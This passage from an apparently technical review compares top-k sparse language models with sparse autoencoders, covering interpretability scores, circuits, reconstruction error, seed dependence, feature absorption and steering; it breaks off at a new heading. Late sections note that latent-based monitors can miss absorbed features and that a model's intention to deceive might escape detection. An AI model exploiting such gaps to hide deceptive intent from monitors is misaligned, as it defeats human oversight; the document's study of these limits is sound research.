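Making a sparse model sparser also takes less extra width than making a dense model sparse. The main model's sparse MLP is eight times as wide as that of the dense model with the same loss, which has M = 4. If the step from K = 64 to K = 8 accounts for a factor of 2.3, the step from no limit to K = 64 accounts for about 3.5. These factors are approximate because each width in the grid is double the last. In Takahashi and colleagues' 8-layer model, by contrast, the step from k = 64 to k = 8 had the larger effect, raising perplexity by 2.62 after the step from no limit to k = 64 had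 raised it by 1.46.

Korznikov and his co-authors argue that an MLP can be made much wider without a matching rise in computation. They cite mixture-of-experts models, which widen the MLP by 8 to 64 times but divide its neurons into blocks and run only a few blocks per token. A plain top-k layer, however, has to compute every pre-activation to find the largest eight. For the main model, that takes about 2.1 million multiplications per token in each layer. The loss-matched dense layer needs about 0.5 million for both of its matrices, so the sparse layer does about four times the arithmetic even on hardware that skips every zero.

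### Sparse layers built for speed

Engineers who want faster models have imposed activation sparsity at larger scale. *Spark Transformer* (You, Wu and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 so that about 8% of the 13,824 neurons in each MLP layer fire. With the same number of parameters, training data and training procedure, the new model came close to the original on standard benchmarks.

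In runs a sixth of the usual length, a Gemma model with plain top-k selection and the same 8% of neurons active lost much more quality. The successful version uses a little under half of each token's vector to select the neurons and the rest to scale the selected neurons' outputs. This also avoids much of the arithmetic in the first matrix, since the second part can skip unselected neurons. Chong You and colleagues had introduced the split to save computation and seem not to have expected the gain in quality.

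The software's standard top-k operation, itself only approximate, slowed training more than tenfold, so the layer uses a faster estimate instead. It computes the mean and standard deviation of its pre-activations and, assuming they follow a bell curve, estimates the threshold that about 8% of them would exceed. It then subtracts this threshold from every pre-activation and sets negative results to zero. The number of active neurons therefore varies a little around the target.

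Other designs don't fix the number of active neurons. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, combined ReLU with an L1 penalty on the activations and report that over 99% of MLP neurons can be inactive with negligible effect on downstream tasks. The number of active neurons in their models varies by token, and the maximum is often orders of magnitude above the average. A top-k layer prevents this variation, which may be part of why plain top-k reduces performance more. *Dynamic sparsity in tree-structured feed-forward layers at scale* (2026) describes 1.3-billion-parameter models that route each token through a tree to a small share of the neurons. With 83% or 94% of neurons inactive, perplexity was typically within 10% of the dense model's, a difference in loss of at most about 0.1.

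Some models become sparse without any such measure. *BitSparse* (2026) reports an 8-billion-parameter model that squares the output of its ReLU, in which 93% of MLP neurons were silent on average. Moderate sparsity in the MLP layers therefore seems possible at scale with little loss in performance. But 8% of 13,824 neurons is still about 1,100 active per layer, far more than the eight in the main story model, and these projects aimed to improve speed or memory use, not to produce neurons with one meaning.

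### What the neurons respond to

The clearest evidence on whether individual neurons are interpretable comes from the story models. Korznikov and colleagues computed automated interpretability scores for 100 random neurons from each of four models. GPT-4o-mini described each neuron based on the texts that activated it most strongly.

| Model | M | K | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 1 | no limit | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
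| Dense, loss-matched | 4 | no limit | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, width-matched | 32 | no limit | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Top-k | 32 | 8 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

Guessing scores 0.5, so the top-k neurons score 0.37 above guessing and the loss-matched dense neurons only 0.11 above. Width alone explains little of the difference. The dense models also use ReLU, and many of their neurons are probably inactive on any given token, so ReLU's milder sparsity isn't enough to match the top-k neurons' score.

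This is strong evidence against the view that sparse training can't produce readable neurons. It also fits the counting argument, since 8,192 neurons per layer is a lot for stories with a small child's vocabulary. A narrow top-k model, such as the one with M = 1 and K = 8, would test that explanation directly, because its neurons should be much harder to describe if width is what matters. The team trained and released this model but reported no score for it.

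Part of the gap may come from how rarely the top-k neurons fire. Each is active on about one token in a thousand on average, so a randomly chosen example where the neuron is inactive will seldom resemble one where it is active, and even a loose description can separate the two. The test is harder for a neuron that fires on a large share of all text. A neuron with two unrelated meanings can also score well if its description lists both.

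Manual inspection of 20 random neurons also found a recognisable concept for each, such as loud noises, stones and crystals, or the moral at the end of a story. The concepts are clearest where the neurons fire strongly. One neuron in the fourth layer fires most on the colon or dash just before a surprise, as when a character sees something strange. At about a tenth of its peak activation, it fires on ordinary words such as "that", "it" and "in". These weak activations could be noise or could carry information that the label leaves out.

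Takahashi and colleagues devised two measures of how selective a neuron is instead of using language models as judges. To calculate one of them, which they call token entropy, they divide the neuron's average activation on each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary by the sum of all these averages. This gives each token a share p, and the entropy is −Σ p log p. It is zero for a neuron that responds to a single token and about 10.4 for one that responds equally to all of them, if the logarithm is natural.

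In the dense 24-layer models, token entropy starts at about 9.4, drops in the middle layers and climbs back to between 8 and 9. In the top-k models it stays between 6 and 7 until the last two layers, where it rises sharply. An entropy of 6.5 corresponds to an even spread over about 670 tokens, and 9.4 to about 12,000.

Some of this drop must come from sparsity itself, because a top-k layer zeroes most activations by design. Suppose a neuron's average activations on four tokens are 4, 3, 2 and 1. Their shares of the total are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy is 1.28. If a cutoff removes the two weaker responses, the shares become 0.57 and 0.43 and the entropy falls to 0.68, even though the neuron's weights have not changed and the two remaining tokens may have nothing in common. Applying the same cutoff to the dense models without retraining them would show how much of the drop arises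 this way, but the paper does not include this control.

The dense baseline is also easy to beat. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) explains that the individual entries of a dense residual stream have no special status. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the surrounding weights to match would change the entries but not the model's outputs, so there is little reason to expect any one entry to mean anything. TopK does give the entries a special status, because it selects among them individually. But dense MLP neurons or SAE latents would have been a fairer comparison, especially since the paper claims interpretability comparable to that of SAEs.

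Their other measure, semantic entropy, is meant to capture whether the tokens that activate a neuron are related in meaning. They select the tokens with high average activation, compute the similarity between each pair's embeddings, sort the similarities into 1,000 bins and take the entropy of the resulting histogram, giving common tokens more weight. The dense model scores 4.3 to 4.4, and the top-k models score 3.0 to 3.7.

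A low score means only that the similarities are all about equal, so tokens that are all equally unrelated would score as low as tokens that are all closely related. The number of selected tokens also affects the score. Three tokens have three pairwise similarities, plus a similarity of 1 between each token and itself, so they fill at most four bins and the entropy cannot exceed 2 bits, whatever the tokens mean. If the top-k neurons pass the selection threshold on fewer tokens, they will tend to score lower for that reason alone.

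### Interventions and circuits

Both teams also changed activations to see how the models would respond. Takahashi and colleagues picked neurons with low semantic entropy and named them after the tokens that activated them most strongly. They then added a constant between 5 and 30 to one neuron at every position while the model continued the phrase "Once upon a time,". An offset that large probably forces the neuron into the top 64 on every token and pushes another neuron out.

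The results are mixed. Without intervention, the story is about two brothers. With the "science" neuron raised, scientists appear and try to understand how the world is changing. With the "number" neuron raised, the text degenerates into strings of number words. With the "work" neuron raised, the story is about a power plant and a huge engine, and the published excerpt never uses the word "work". These neurons clearly influence the output, but there is only one continuation for each and no comparison with randomly chosen neurons, so the results can't establish that the neurons represent the concepts in their labels.

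The "work" neuron can also be traced through training and from layer to layer, because it is always entry 894 of the residual stream. Up to about 1,000 steps, it responded selectively to "work" only in the lower layers, but later it did so in nearly all of them. This experiment would be awkward with SAEs, because SAEs fitted to separate checkpoints learn different latents that researchers must first match up. Built-in units have a practical advantage here, though the experiment traced only one neuron. Its presence in nearly every layer need not mean that each layer computes the concept afresh, since the residual stream may just carry the value along.

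Korznikov and colleagues looked for circuits in their main model. Given the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model assigns "eat" a probability of 0.98. They searched for the smallest set of MLP neurons that would keep at least 95% of that probability when all other MLP neurons were set to zero, and found a set of 11. Removing those 11 neurons cut the probability to a fifth, whereas removing 11 random neurons had almost no effect.

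The circuit is easy to follow. Neurons in the first layer respond to "for", "something" and "to", and other neurons in the first two layers represent a named character and hunger. Neurons in the last three layers promote verbs and then "eat" itself. Setting the hunger neuron to minus five times its normal activation made "eat", "eating" and "ate" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" more likely.

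They repeated the search on 15 other prompts. For 15 of the 16 prompts, the search reached the 95% mark within 50 neurons, with a median of 12 and a range from 3 to 49. At most 40 MLP neurons can fire on any one token (eight in each of five layers), but the circuits can also include neurons that fired earlier in the prompt.

Some small circuits are incomplete. Three neurons are enough to predict "mirror" after a sentence about brushing hair, but the model still assigns the word 90% of its original probability when they are removed. Ten neurons are enough to predict "read", and removing them leaves about 60% of the word's original probability.

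The dense models were not searched for circuits, so it isn't clear how much smaller the sparse models' circuits are. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control subject-verb agreement in a dense model. That is more than 12, but the circuit covers a whole benchmark rather than a single prompt, and the models differ. The result suggests that dense circuits are smaller than one would expect from the polysemanticity of dense neurons.

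### What stays dense

Neither design makes the whole model sparse. In Takahashi and colleagues' models, the vector passed between layers is sparse, but the neurons inside each MLP layer and the attention layers, which move information between tokens, are not. The last two layers are dense throughout. A neuron in these MLP layers can respond to several features, as in any other transformer, and the sparse vector shows only the result of the calculation.

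The story models have the reverse arrangement, with sparse MLP neurons and a dense residual stream. The main model's five MLP layers write to that stream with 40,960 value vectors, but only 256 directions in it can be mutually perpendicular. If the neurons represent thousands of different features, the stream must hold them in superposition. Attention reads from this stream, but the circuit searches left attention in place and counted only MLP neurons. The stream may also hold the information that lets the model use one neuron for several kinds of text without confusing them, as in Chen and Olah's example.

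Readable neurons can therefore coexist with features that nobody sees, and Anthropic had already met this problem in 2022. Elhage and colleagues replaced the usual activation function of the MLP layer with one they called SoLU, which multiplies each pre-activation by its softmax, its share of the total after exponentiation:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Large values suppress small ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature concentrated in one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), stays almost unchanged, while a feature spread evenly over four neurons, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. This competition is softer than TopK's, but it is also meant to make features line up with neurons.

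On its own, SoLU made neurons look much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Elhage and his co-authors recovered the lost performance by adding LayerNorm, an operation that rescales a vector to a standard size, after SoLU. Models with up to 50 billion parameters then performed like ordinary ones within about 5% of their size. In a blinded test, some of the co-authors spent a minute or two on each neuron and marked it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. The proportion of neurons marked interpretable rose from about 35% in ordinary models to 60% in SoLU models with up to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the largest model, which had 64 layers.

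Adding LayerNorm after SoLU had a drawback, because it amplified features that SoLU had shrunk for being spread over several neurons. In a layer of four neurons, for example, SoLU turns the input (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). It turns (1, 1, 0, 0), a feature spread over two neurons, into about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), which someone inspecting the activations would dismiss as weak. LayerNorm then turns the first into (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6) and the second into (1, 1, −1, −1). These have the same length, so the rest of the model receives the spread-out feature at full strength.

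Elhage and colleagues found signs that their models used this loophole. One author sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", and far more of the weak activations were unrelated to either word after LayerNorm than before it. His sorting was informal and not blinded. The team concluded that SoLU makes some features easier to read but may hide others more deeply. They later lost confidence in their main measure too, because a neuron can have one meaning when it fires strongly and several when it fires weakly. The same doubt applies to the top-k story models, since GPT-4o-mini wrote its descriptions from the strongest activations.

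Unlike SoLU, TopK sets every unit outside the top k to exactly zero, so rescaling cannot recover its activation. Features can still persist in weak activations within the top k, in combinations of active units and in the parts of the model that stay dense. The last of these seems to happen in the final two layers of the models that Takahashi and colleagues trained. Leaving those layers dense removed about two thirds of the perplexity increase that full sparsity caused in the 8-layer model, and in the 24-layer models the neurons become unselective again in these layers.

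## Measurements of sparse autoencoders on dense models

A researcher can fit an SAE to any part of an ordinary model, including the parts that the top-k designs leave dense, without retraining the model. It is unclear how well the SAE's latents match what the model computes.

### The one-layer study of 2023

Bricken and colleagues trained their one-layer transformer on 100 billion tokens, then collected 8 billion activation vectors from its 512 MLP neurons. They fitted SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents to these vectors. The SAE they studied most has 4,096 latents, eight per neuron. Because 460 of these never or almost never fired, Bricken and colleagues left them out of their ratings.

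One latent responds to Arabic script. Arabic is rare in the training text but makes up 81% of the tokens on which this latent fires, and 98% of those on which it fires strongly. The neuron that correlates best with it responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so looking only at neurons would have missed the feature. Subtracting the latent's contribution from the activations made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. The SAE had no access to those predictions during training, so this is evidence that the model uses the latent's direction and that the SAE did not just find a pattern in the text. The team chose this latent partly because Arabic characters are easy to identify by computer.

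In a broader check, Jermyn rated 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He saw examples from the whole range of activation strengths, whereas the SoLU test mainly used the strongest ones. The median score for neurons was 0, meaning he could not even guess what the neuron represented. The median for latents was 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. Jermyn was the only rater and also a co-author, which weakens the evidence, but the gap is very large.

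Anthropic's language model Claude also predicted the activations of latents better than those of neurons. Claude was then given explanations of units and judged which tokens each unit would make more likely. It was right 58% of the time for neurons and 74% for latents, which is about halfway between guessing (50%) and perfect accuracy. The explanations therefore carry some information about how latents affect the output. All these comparisons use the neurons of a dense model, so they don't show how latents compare with the neurons of a top-k model.

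### Claude 3 Sonnet and the newer designs

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) fitted three SAEs to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. They found latents for much more abstract features than those found in a one-layer model. One fires on errors in computer code, including misspelled variable names and division by zero, in several programming languages, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Forcing this latent to a high value on correct code made the model produce a false error message. When the researchers forced it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the fault.

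Most of these latents don't closely match any single neuron. In a random subset of latents from the smallest SAE, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer. In an automated comparison of 100 random latents with 100 random neurons, the latents were clearly easier to explain.

The three SAEs differ mainly in width:

| Latents | Dead | Alive (approx.) | Latents for San Francisco |
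|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million | 1 |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

Nearly two thirds of the largest SAE was therefore wasted. Both Anthropic studies used a ReLU with an L1 penalty, a design researchers have since replaced. Gao and colleagues had only 7% dead latents in an SAE with 16 million latents, after starting the encoder and decoder with matching weights and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to predict the reconstruction error. Bussmann and colleagues then modified their TopK rule to create BatchTopK. With an average of 32 active latents, they report lower reconstruction error and a smaller rise in prediction loss than with TopK on both GPT-2 small and Google's Gemma 2 2B.

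Researchers outside the large laboratories no longer have to train their own SAEs, because public collections exist for the Gemma, Llama and Qwen model families. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection that covers every layer of two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with separate JumpReLU SAEs for the residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output.

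The figures for dead latents and reconstruction from 2023 and early 2024 are therefore out of date, but the finding that many latents have a recognisable meaning and affect the output accordingly doesn't depend on the old design.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE splits the activation vector x into its reconstruction x̂ and the reconstruction error e:

x = x̂ + e

In the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs, the reconstruction x̂ accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activation x, leaving up to 35% in the error e. Because variance is a squared quantity, at 35% the typical length of e is about 0.6 (the square root of 0.35) times the typical distance of x from its average.

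The variance alone doesn't measure how much e affects the model's predictions, so researchers also measure the prediction loss with x̂ in place of x. In the one-layer model, replacing the MLP activations with the main SAE's output recovered 79% of the loss reduction that the MLP layer provides. An SAE with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%.

For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues report 98.2% for their 16-million-latent SAE. This figure isn't comparable with the 79%, because zeroing a residual stream does far more damage than zeroing one MLP layer. The SAE looks far worse by the measure they prefer, since GPT-4 running on its reconstructions had the loss of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. They substituted the reconstructions at one layer, five sixths of the way through the network, and substituting at several layers would probably do more damage.

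A wider SAE would have reduced the error, but perhaps only to a point. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the normalised error L of their GPT-4 SAEs with n latents, of which k are active:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The second term doesn't contain n, so widening the SAE can't reduce it. At k = 32, the formula gives an error of 0.36 for a million latents and 0.30 for 16 million, with a floor of 0.20. This floor comes from extrapolating a fitted curve, so its exact value means little. Gao and colleagues suggest that some of the activation may be noise, or may have a structure other than a sparse sum of directions. An SAE loses nothing of interest by omitting noise, but if the activation has another structure, no SAE of this kind can capture that part of the model's computation.

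The GPT-4 figure dates from 2024, and newer studies mostly report the change in loss or the fraction of loss recovered instead of equivalent compute. They show that reconstruction error and prediction loss can rank autoencoders differently. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had a lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at all three sparsity levels tested, but it raised the loss less only at the sparsest, with 16 active latents. JumpReLU apparently makes larger errors in directions that affect the loss less.

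The effect of a reconstruction on performance also depends on its position in the network. In the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, He and colleagues found that reconstructions of the residual stream and the MLP outputs preserved most of the model's performance in the first two layers. Performance dropped markedly at the next few layers and then gradually recovered with depth. Reconstructions of attention outputs reduced performance more than the other two. Increasing the number of active latents from 80 to 160 hardly changed the variance explained but generally improved the loss. A figure for one layer, like the one for GPT-4, may therefore be a poor guide to the rest of the network.

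### Who bears the cost

The SAE's rise in loss does not affect people who use the dense model, because that model runs unchanged and researchers substitute reconstructions only to test the SAE. The rise shows how much predictive information the SAE's latents fail to capture. By contrast, the 0.22 rise in loss that Takahashi and colleagues measured in their largest top-k model affects anyone who uses that model.

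Fitting SAEs to a trained model still takes compute. Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE on 40 billion tokens, and the dense model has to process each of these tokens to produce the activations. A full set of SAEs can also have more weights than the model it is fitted to. An SAE with 32,768 latents for GPT-2 small's 768-entry residual stream has about 50 million weights, so one for each of the model's 12 layers adds up to 600 million, roughly five times as many as GPT-2 small has. The collection that He and colleagues trained used 14 data-centre GPUs, which is modest by the standards of model training. Monitoring latents while the model is in use also requires running the encoder each time.

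The token counts may be higher than necessary for some purposes. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs of four designs on 5, 25, 50 or 500 million tokens. The loss under reconstruction was only modestly worse with 5 million tokens than with 500 million, and with 25 million it was generally very close to the 500-million result. Automated interpretability scores didn't improve consistently with more data, and in several settings they fell.

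### A guarantee for the prediction loss

A measured rise in loss is an average over the text that the researchers happened to test. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, derive a bound that holds for new text from the same source with a chosen probability. They start from a frozen model M and an SAE that someone has already trained. They run both on calibration text and collect the set of latents that ever appear among the top k. They then prove that

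R(M) ≤ R(h) + ε + Δη

R(M) is the average loss of the intact model over all text from the source, and R(h) is the loss when the model runs on reconstructions that use only latents from the collected set. The term ε is the average gap in loss between the intact model and the model running on ordinary reconstructions. The remaining term covers text that needs a latent outside the set. In it, η is the probability of such text and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal estimate R(h), ε and η on held-out text and add a margin for sampling error. The margin shrinks as the number of texts grows.

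They call the bound informative if it is below the loss of a predictor that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The bound was informative for GPT-2 small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. In Llama-3-8B, later layers were much easier to certify, because the SAEs reconstructed them better and the few remaining layers amplified the error less. GPT-2 small showed little of this pattern.

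The standard is low. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so uniform guessing gives a loss of 15.6 bits per token. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 5 bits and the reconstructions raise it to 9.7, which raises perplexity from 32 to over 800. The gap ε is then 4.7 bits. If η is 1% and Δ is 19 bits, the last term adds 0.2, and the margin for 10,000 texts at 95% confidence is about 0.8. The bound comes to 15.4 bits, which still passes even though the reconstruction has ruined the model. A certificate is therefore much more informative when its bound is far below 15.6 bits than when it barely passes.

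Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal point out that bounding the intact model's loss directly would give a tighter result but would not involve an SAE. They also limit their claim to predictive behaviour. Two models can compute the same probability for the correct token by different steps, so even a tight certificate wouldn't show that the latents are the units the model computes with.

### Latents that depend on the random seed

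An SAE's weights start at random values set by a seed. If SAEs recovered the model's real features, changing the seed should change only the order of the latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by fitting two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, to the sixth MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. They trained both on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

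They then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other so that the cosine similarity between paired weight vectors was as high as possible overall. They called a latent shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each case. This threshold isn't especially strict, since it allows an angle of about 45 degrees, but only 42% of latents met the criteria. With nine seeds, about 35% of an average SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, only 30% were shared between two seeds.

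Latents that recurred across seeds had higher interpretability scores on average, but many unmatched latents, which appeared in only one SAE, also scored well. One unmatched latent fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and fires on characters inside longer words, often in other languages. A single SAE is therefore likely to miss features that another run would find.

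Overlap between seeds fell as Paulo and Belrose added latents or let more be active, and rose with longer training. ReLU and Gated SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity, so the TopK rule may have made latents less reproducible even though it improved reconstruction. This difference probably explains part of the contrast with earlier results, in which more than 90% of latents recurred in smaller ReLU SAEs for GPT-2. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) likewise described its training runs as robust to the seed, after comparing two seeds at three layers.

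Paulo and Belrose learnt that Google DeepMind had used the same random seed for every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection. They suspect that the shared seed explains some of the success other researchers had in matching latents between neighbouring layers.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a more reassuring account of this instability. They estimated the probability that a latent similar to each one they studied would reappear in an independently trained SAE. The latents likely to reappear carry most of the information that matters for reconstruction and prediction. Each unstable latent has little effect by itself, and most respond to rare surface patterns in the text. The unstable latents still reflect real structure, because SAEs trained with different seeds recover the same low-dimensional region of activation space but divide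 it up differently.

Two SAEs can find the same plane in activation space and still share no latents. Suppose some property of the text moves the activation around evenly in all directions within a plane, and one SAE covers the plane with three latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Rotating these latents by 60 degrees gives another SAE, with latents at 60, 180 and 300 degrees, that reconstructs the activations exactly as well on average. Each latent is now 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine of 0.5, so Paulo and Belrose's test would count none of them as shared. There is no more reason to treat one set of three directions as the model's own than the other.

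This explanation makes the 42% figure somewhat less concerning, because it suggests that two SAEs can support similar conclusions about a model's main computations even when thousands of their individual latents differ. It is less reassuring for anyone who is looking for a rare feature or who treats each latent as a unit that the model uses.

### Attempts to make latents reproducible

More training data continues to stabilize an SAE's latents long after it has stopped improving reconstruction. Ghosh and colleagues used a matching test like that of Paulo and Belrose to compare their smaller runs on Gemma 2 2B with a run on 500 million tokens. With BatchTopK, only 2% of latents matched those of the longer run after 5 million tokens, and 29% matched after 50 million. An SAE can therefore reach almost its final reconstruction quality while nearly all of its latents would still change with more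 training.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under four assumptions, SAEs trained on a sample of the data and on all of it converge to the same latents. One assumption is that the best solution is unique apart from the order of the latents. The plane example violates this assumption because every rotation is equally good, so no amount of data would make the runs agree.

Another approach, from *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026), is to change the SAE itself. Each latent has an encoder vector that detects the feature and a decoder vector that writes it into the reconstruction, and the paper defines an alignment score as the inner product of the two. In ordinary SAEs, many latents score near 1 and many others near 0. Latents with higher scores are more likely to have a close match in another SAE (a correlation of 0.65) and are somewhat easier to explain (a correlation of 0.32).

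A latent that reconstructs x perfectly by itself has a score of 1. If its encoder is w and its decoder is d, then x = (w·x)d. Taking the inner product of both sides with w gives w·x = (w·x)(w·d), so w·d must be 1. Brzozowski and Chung enforce this for every latent. They train a free vector a and add the multiple of d that gives the resulting encoder an inner product of exactly 1 with d. For example, if d is (1, 0) and a is (0.3, 0.5), they add 0.7d to get the encoder (1, 0.5).

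Most of the SAEs, for Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, were trained on 50 million tokens of text. Roughly 20% of the latents were dead in standard ReLU SAEs with about 4,000 latents, and the constraint reduced this almost to zero. It also made SAEs trained from different seeds more similar throughout training, including TopK SAEs with 65,000 latents. But it cannot select a single solution in the plane example, because rotating the encoder and decoder vectors together leaves their inner product unchanged. The constraint seems to remove badly trained latents more than it identifies a uniquely correct set.

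### Splitting and absorption

Even with a fixed seed, an SAE's latents depend on its width. San Francisco has one latent in the smallest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE and eleven more specific ones in the largest, a pattern researchers call feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues also found it in one of their wider SAEs, which had more than a hundred latents for the word "the" in different contexts. A wider SAE can also represent something new. The two larger Sonnet SAEs have a group of earthquake latents with no counterpart among related latents in the smallest.

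Leask and colleagues argue that splitting does not end at some smallest unit. As Paulo and Belrose summarise the work, a "meta-SAE", an SAE applied to another SAE's latents, can break these latents down into more specific ones. The latents of a particular SAE are therefore not indivisible units of the model's representation. A researcher has to choose a level of detail, and the SAE's loss does not identify one width as the correct one.

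Feature absorption causes a more serious error, because it makes a latent's label unreliable. The standard example from Chanin and colleagues involves a general latent for words that start with L and a specific one for the token "lion". The general latent should fire on "lion" but often does not. Training for sparsity favours this because, if the specific latent's direction includes the "starts with L" component, the SAE can represent both features with one active latent instead of two. The same reduction in active latents favoured joint latents in the three-feature example of Mencattini and colleagues.

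The examples that activate the general latent most strongly would still all be words starting with L, so neither a person nor a language model reviewing them would notice a problem. The error shows up only when someone checks words on which the latent should have fired but didn't. A monitor that relied on the general latent would miss those cases.

Absorption probably isn't the main cause of the seed dependence. Paulo and Belrose found no sign of it in their MLP SAEs, although they caution that the available test was designed mainly for the residual stream. More training data doesn't reliably reduce absorption. Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on less data often had less absorption than those trained on 500 million tokens.

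### Latents as classifiers and controls

Latents could describe a model imperfectly and still be useful, for example to detect whether a text has some property, such as positive sentiment. The usual tool for this is a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations with labelled examples. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 yes-or-no detection tasks. For each task, they fitted a logistic curve to turn each latent's value into a probability, then kept the latent that did best. The best latent usually did much better than the best single entry of the residual stream, and TopK SAEs generally did better than ReLU ones.

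This shows that SAEs concentrate recognisable properties in single units, but not that they beat ordinary probes. As Elhage and colleagues explained, single entries of a dense residual stream have no special status, so they are a weak baseline. GPT-2 small also has only 768 of them, compared with tens of thousands of latents from which to choose the best. An ordinary linear probe can combine all 768 entries of x, and the latents are computed from x, so they contain no information that x lacks. An SAE can therefore help only by making the relevant information easier to find, for instance when there are few labelled examples.

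Single-latent probing is also a poor indicator of whether the latents are stable. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, accuracy was about the same after 5 million tokens, when the latents had hardly begun to match, as after 500 million.

Latents, unlike a classifier, also provide a way to edit one property while leaving others alone. Brzozowski and Chung tested this with a classifier that predicts a person's profession from the latents. Profession correlates with gender in the training data, so the classifier learns to use both. They set the latents that represent gender to zero and measured accuracy on balanced data. Aligned training improved the result at every sparsity level on Pythia 160M, but on Gemma 2 2B the standard SAE was slightly better when few latents were active.

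The other common use is steering, in which a researcher adds a latent's direction to the activations while the model writes, to push the text towards some concept. For *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs, covering five designs and six sparsity levels on each of three models. They ranked the SAEs by automated interpretability score and, separately, by steering performance. To score steering, a language model judged whether the text contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.30, which means that the more interpretable of two randomly chosen SAEs is also better at steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the rankings were unrelated.

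Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much each one changed the model's confidence in its next token. This improved steering scores by about half compared with the best existing selection method, and interpretability no longer correlated with steering scores. A latent that is easy to describe may therefore have little effect when its activation is increased. The automated interpretability score is the main evidence that each latent has one meaning. Its weak correlation with the latents' effects is a reason not to assume that the model uses a latent in its computation just because the latent is easy to describe.

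### When a feature doesn't appear

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in their 34-million-latent SAE. The model has information about the other boroughs, so either the SAE lacked latents for them or the search missed them. The search checked only the five most active latents for each name.

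How often a concept occurs in text largely determines whether it gets its own latent. Templeton and colleagues tested this on chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when it appeared slightly less than once per N tokens, where N is the number of living latents. For the largest SAE, N is about 12 million. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need roughly a billion living latents to have the same chance.

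An SAE's reconstruction can include a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which an SAE could identify by combining a latent for large cities that aren't capitals with one for places in New York State. A search for a single New York City latent would find nothing, even though the SAE had captured the information. The dense model may also store the concept as a combination of features, in which case there is no single feature to find.

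A researcher can check an SAE's latents for London boroughs against the model's answers. This is much harder for a property such as an intention to deceive, which Templeton and colleagues consider relevant to safety, because the model's answers might not reveal it. If researchers find no latent for it, the model may lack the feature, or the feature may be too rare for an SAE of that width to learn. A more specific latent may also have absorbed it, an SAE trained with another seed might have found it, or it may lie in the reconstruction error.

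## Tests that set the two routes side by side

A fair test of the two routes would need a top-k model and a loss-matched dense model trained on the same data. Researchers would fit an SAE to the dense model, then score its latents and the top-k neurons by the same procedure. In the two main papers on top-k language models, Korznikov et al. and Takahashi et al. used the units of dense models as their baseline rather than SAE latents.

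### Sparse experts and SAE latents

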